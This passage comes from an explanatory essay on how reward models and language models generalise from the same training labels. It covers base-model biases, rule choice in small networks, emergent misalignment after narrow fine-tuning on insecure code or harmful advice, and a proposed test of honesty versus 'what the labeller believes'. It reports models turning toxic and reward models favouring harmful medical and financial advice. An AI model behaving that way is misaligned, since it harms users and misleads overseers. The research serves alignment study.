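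These reward models came from several developers, so differences in their training data could have caused the pattern. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), had the same limitation. It compared how public reward models ranked the same items and found an average Kendall correlation of 0.55, which means two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 77.5% of the time. Their correlation with human rankings was only 0.29, or about 64.5% agreement on pairs.

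Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models themselves and found the same preferences in the probabilities they gave to words, even before any instruction training. To find the words that distinguish the two families most, they gave each word the score

½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma gave a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gave it 0.4, it would score 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. The first factor keeps very rare words from dominating the list. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" came top with 0.50, and "Love" came last apart from a formatting mark, with −0.39. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with size.

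They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. During that time, scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama model.

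More comparisons helped, and which of two datasets they came from mattered little. Christian and colleagues used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons and conclude that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. But Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, still differed from Llama at 106,000. A striking gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

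The labellers may never have meant to rank love against freedom, so neither Llama nor Gemma is necessarily wrong about the intended concept. The results show that where labels provide little guidance, much of the answer comes from the base model. The labels did contain some indirect information, since adding more of them brought Llama and Gemma closer together.

The base model also affects accuracy on questions that do have a right answer. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same data. The best scored up to 14% higher on a benchmark than one built on a Llama model of similar size. Even a little extra training of the same base model before reward training can matter. A reward model built on the original Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 93.9% of ordinary chat comparisons but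 only 53.7% of harder ones, barely better than guessing. One built on a version fine-tuned on demonstrations was correct on 95.3% and 70.8%, respectively.

Language models trained on human feedback show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological theory of how speakers weigh competing aims in polite speech to study these models. They found that the largest shifts in the models' values came early in training, and that the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback dataset or the training method.

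### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Llama and Gemma differ in degree, but learners can also adopt distinct rules that fit all their training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up such a case by training 79 small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because these were always the same word in the training sentences.

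The main-clause rule turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into the question "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule turns it into the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models made no errors on familiar kinds of sentence, but on this new kind they split into two clusters, one for each rule. Going by the figures Li and colleagues report, about 53 leaned towards the main-clause rule and 26 towards the other. The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their starting values and the order in which they saw the data.

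In a second task, 270 networks learned to classify strings of brackets. The training strings were consistent with two rules. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so "())(" is valid under the first rule but not the second. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either. Some one-layer networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, which nobody had intended. They had not done this on familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors.

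Li and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights that people often expect to favour simpler rules. It pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule, but one- and three-layer networks towards the counting rule. So the "simpler" rule depended on the network, as we would expect from Goodman's argument about green and grue. This makes it risky to assume a learner will prefer the concept that looks simpler to people.

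A network's internal workings partly predicted which rule it would follow. Some bracket networks had attention patterns that tracked nesting on familiar strings, and 96% of the multilayer networks with such a pattern followed the nesting rule. But about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such pattern. For the questions, a similar sign was right 76% of the time. A developer might therefore get some idea of which concept a reward model had learned without a test case on which the candidate concepts disagree. But she would have to know which candidates to look for, and she might not be able to check the signs as Li and colleagues did, against hundreds of networks whose behaviour they had already measured.

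None of these networks was pretrained on human text, and they learned from single labels or example sentences rather than comparisons. They show that which of two sensible rules a network learns can depend partly on chance, even when it performs perfectly. Whether this happens with a pretrained model depends on how strongly its pretraining favours one of the rules.

### A broad lesson from narrow data

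Pretraining can lead a model to learn a much broader rule than the fine-tuning data require. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the chatbots then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

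The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and something like "behave badly". Experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict that models would learn the second lesson. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* later showed the effect in three families of models, including in a model with only half a billion parameters. The effect did not appear when the examples had an educational framing, which suggests that the implied reason for an example influences what a model learns from it, much as explicit reasons did in the experiments on refusals.

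Those chatbots learned from demonstrations. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash extended the finding to reward models, which learn from comparisons. They took two strong public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, whose developers had trained them on 26 million comparisons. They trained each on another 1,000 comparisons that marked the harmful answer to a medical question as better than the sound one. In a separate experiment, they used financial questions.

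Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer on a test covering eight kinds of advice. In the seven untrained areas, it preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of cases after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. After medical training, it preferred harmful advice in every case about home safety but in only 55% of cases about relationships. On open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer 16.9% of the time after medical training and 36.9% after financial training.

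A general benchmark would barely have revealed the problem, because the model's overall score fell by only about 5 points and stayed above that of the unmodified Qwen-based model. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite answer was labelled as better. It then preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test cases, so narrow training alone did some damage, but far less than the main experiment did.

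The control training, on politeness, also weakened the original preference. The average lead of sound answers over harmful ones fell from 37 points to 3, and the angle between the network's representations of the two shrank from 27.6 degrees to about 4. The angle also shrank in the harmful training, but there the harmful answers ended up closer to the direction that the final layer scores highly. Part of the effect may therefore come from narrow training in general, which leaves a reward model's scores for sound and harmful answers so close that a small further change can reverse their order.

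Puri and Prakash also trained the language models behind the two reward models on the same 1,000 medical comparisons. The Llama language model then favoured harmful advice in 66.8% of test cases, up from 24.8%, while the Qwen one rose only from 22.5% to 30.0%. The reward models reached 87.6% and 91.5%. The four models therefore generalised quite differently from the same labels, although the measures aren't strictly equivalent, because a language model gives no score and the team used the probability it assigned to each answer instead.

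In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the broad lesson when they can also learn the narrow one. In a forum post on this work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the team describes models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. To produce these models, the team had to penalise changes in behaviour in other areas. That penalty supplies information that the medical examples lack, namely that nothing else should change.

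Without the penalty, training favours the broad lesson, and Soligo and colleagues found two measurable reasons for this. The broad lesson fits the training examples better for a change of the same size in the network's parameters. Small disturbances to the parameters also worsen its fit less.

A general tendency to behave badly fits medical examples better than a rule about medicine does, which seems odd. A reader of the post suggested that the narrow rule needs a condition, "if the question is medical", which sometimes fails to trigger. A model that always behaves badly needs no such condition. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a model that gives the expected word a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, but one that gives it 0.001 incurs 6.9. If the condition failed for one word in twenty, the average penalty would rise by about 0.31.

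The preference also seems hard to remove by adjusting the training procedure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 schedules for how fast one model learned, and none improved the model's behaviour elsewhere without fitting the training data less well. The data do make a difference, according to *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*. Misbehaviour spreads more readily to questions structured like the training questions, as it does when the prompts leave more room for a coherent harmful answer.

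### What the learners' biases favour

These results are reassuring about grue-like concepts. The models tended to drop the arbitrary-looking condition in "prefer harmful answers to medical questions and sound answers to all others", and gronesty has a similar condition because it reverses at a cut-off date. If training generally disfavours such conditions, a developer has an empirical reason to expect honesty rather than gronesty and doesn't have to rely on her own sense of what is simple. But she shouldn't trust this completely, since the one-layer bracket networks used one rule on familiar strings and another on new ones.

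A bias against extra conditions doesn't steer a learner away from "the answer the labeller believes", because that concept has no extra conditions. Choosing between it and honesty is more like choosing between the first auxiliary and the main-clause auxiliary, where chance was enough to make similar networks choose differently. A large pretrained model's own concepts may favour honesty, but none of these experiments tested that pair of concepts.

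The same bias can also spread labellers' mistakes. If labellers are systematically wrong about one subject, a reward model trained on their labels may also misjudge subjects they labelled correctly. Puri and Prakash reversed every label in their harmful training set. Ordinary labelling errors are far less extreme, so it is unclear how often they have this effect.

### Larger models and a more direct test

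It is not clear whether larger models will agree more. Li and colleagues note that greater scale reduces random variation without eliminating it. Training on more text may also leave less of what a model learns to chance. But the disagreement that Eisenstein and colleagues found between pretraining runs persisted up to 3 billion parameters, and the difference between Llama and Gemma over love and freedom grew with model size up to 70 billion. The Llama and Gemma comparison used language models before any reward training, so it doesn't show how many labels would be needed to remove the difference at that size. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models only at 2 and 3 billion parameters, and call for formal scaling laws that cover both model size and the quantity of data.

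A more direct test would train many reward models on identical comparisons that fit both "honest" and "believed by the labeller", then see how they judge cases where the two differ. The comparisons could be between reviews of computer code. In the training pairs, the labellers would be able to find every flaw. In the test pairs, the experimenters would plant flaws that the labellers reliably missed, then check whether each reward model preferred the review that reported the flaw or the one that called the code sound. The reward models would need enough skill to detect the planted flaws, because otherwise a wrong verdict might show only that they had missed them too.

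The experimenters would have to vary the pretraining seed, the base model, its size and the number of comparisons separately. If the results varied with the seed or base model, that would mean the labels did not determine the concept and it depended on the learner. If nearly all learners preferred the honest review, and larger ones did so more often, that would be good evidence that they already have the right concept. But they might also converge on "believed by the labeller", in which case their agreement would not show that they had learned the right concept.

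Such a test would need many separate pretraining runs. If five independent learners all chose honesty, up to 45% of such learners could still choose something else, at 95% confidence. If twenty all chose honesty, that limit would fall to about 14%. Fine-tuning one base model twenty times wouldn't produce twenty independent learners, because the copies would share whatever biases the base model acquired in pretraining. Few organisations could afford to pretrain twenty very large models, but they could run the test on small ones, see how the results change with size, and check whether the trend holds for existing large models.
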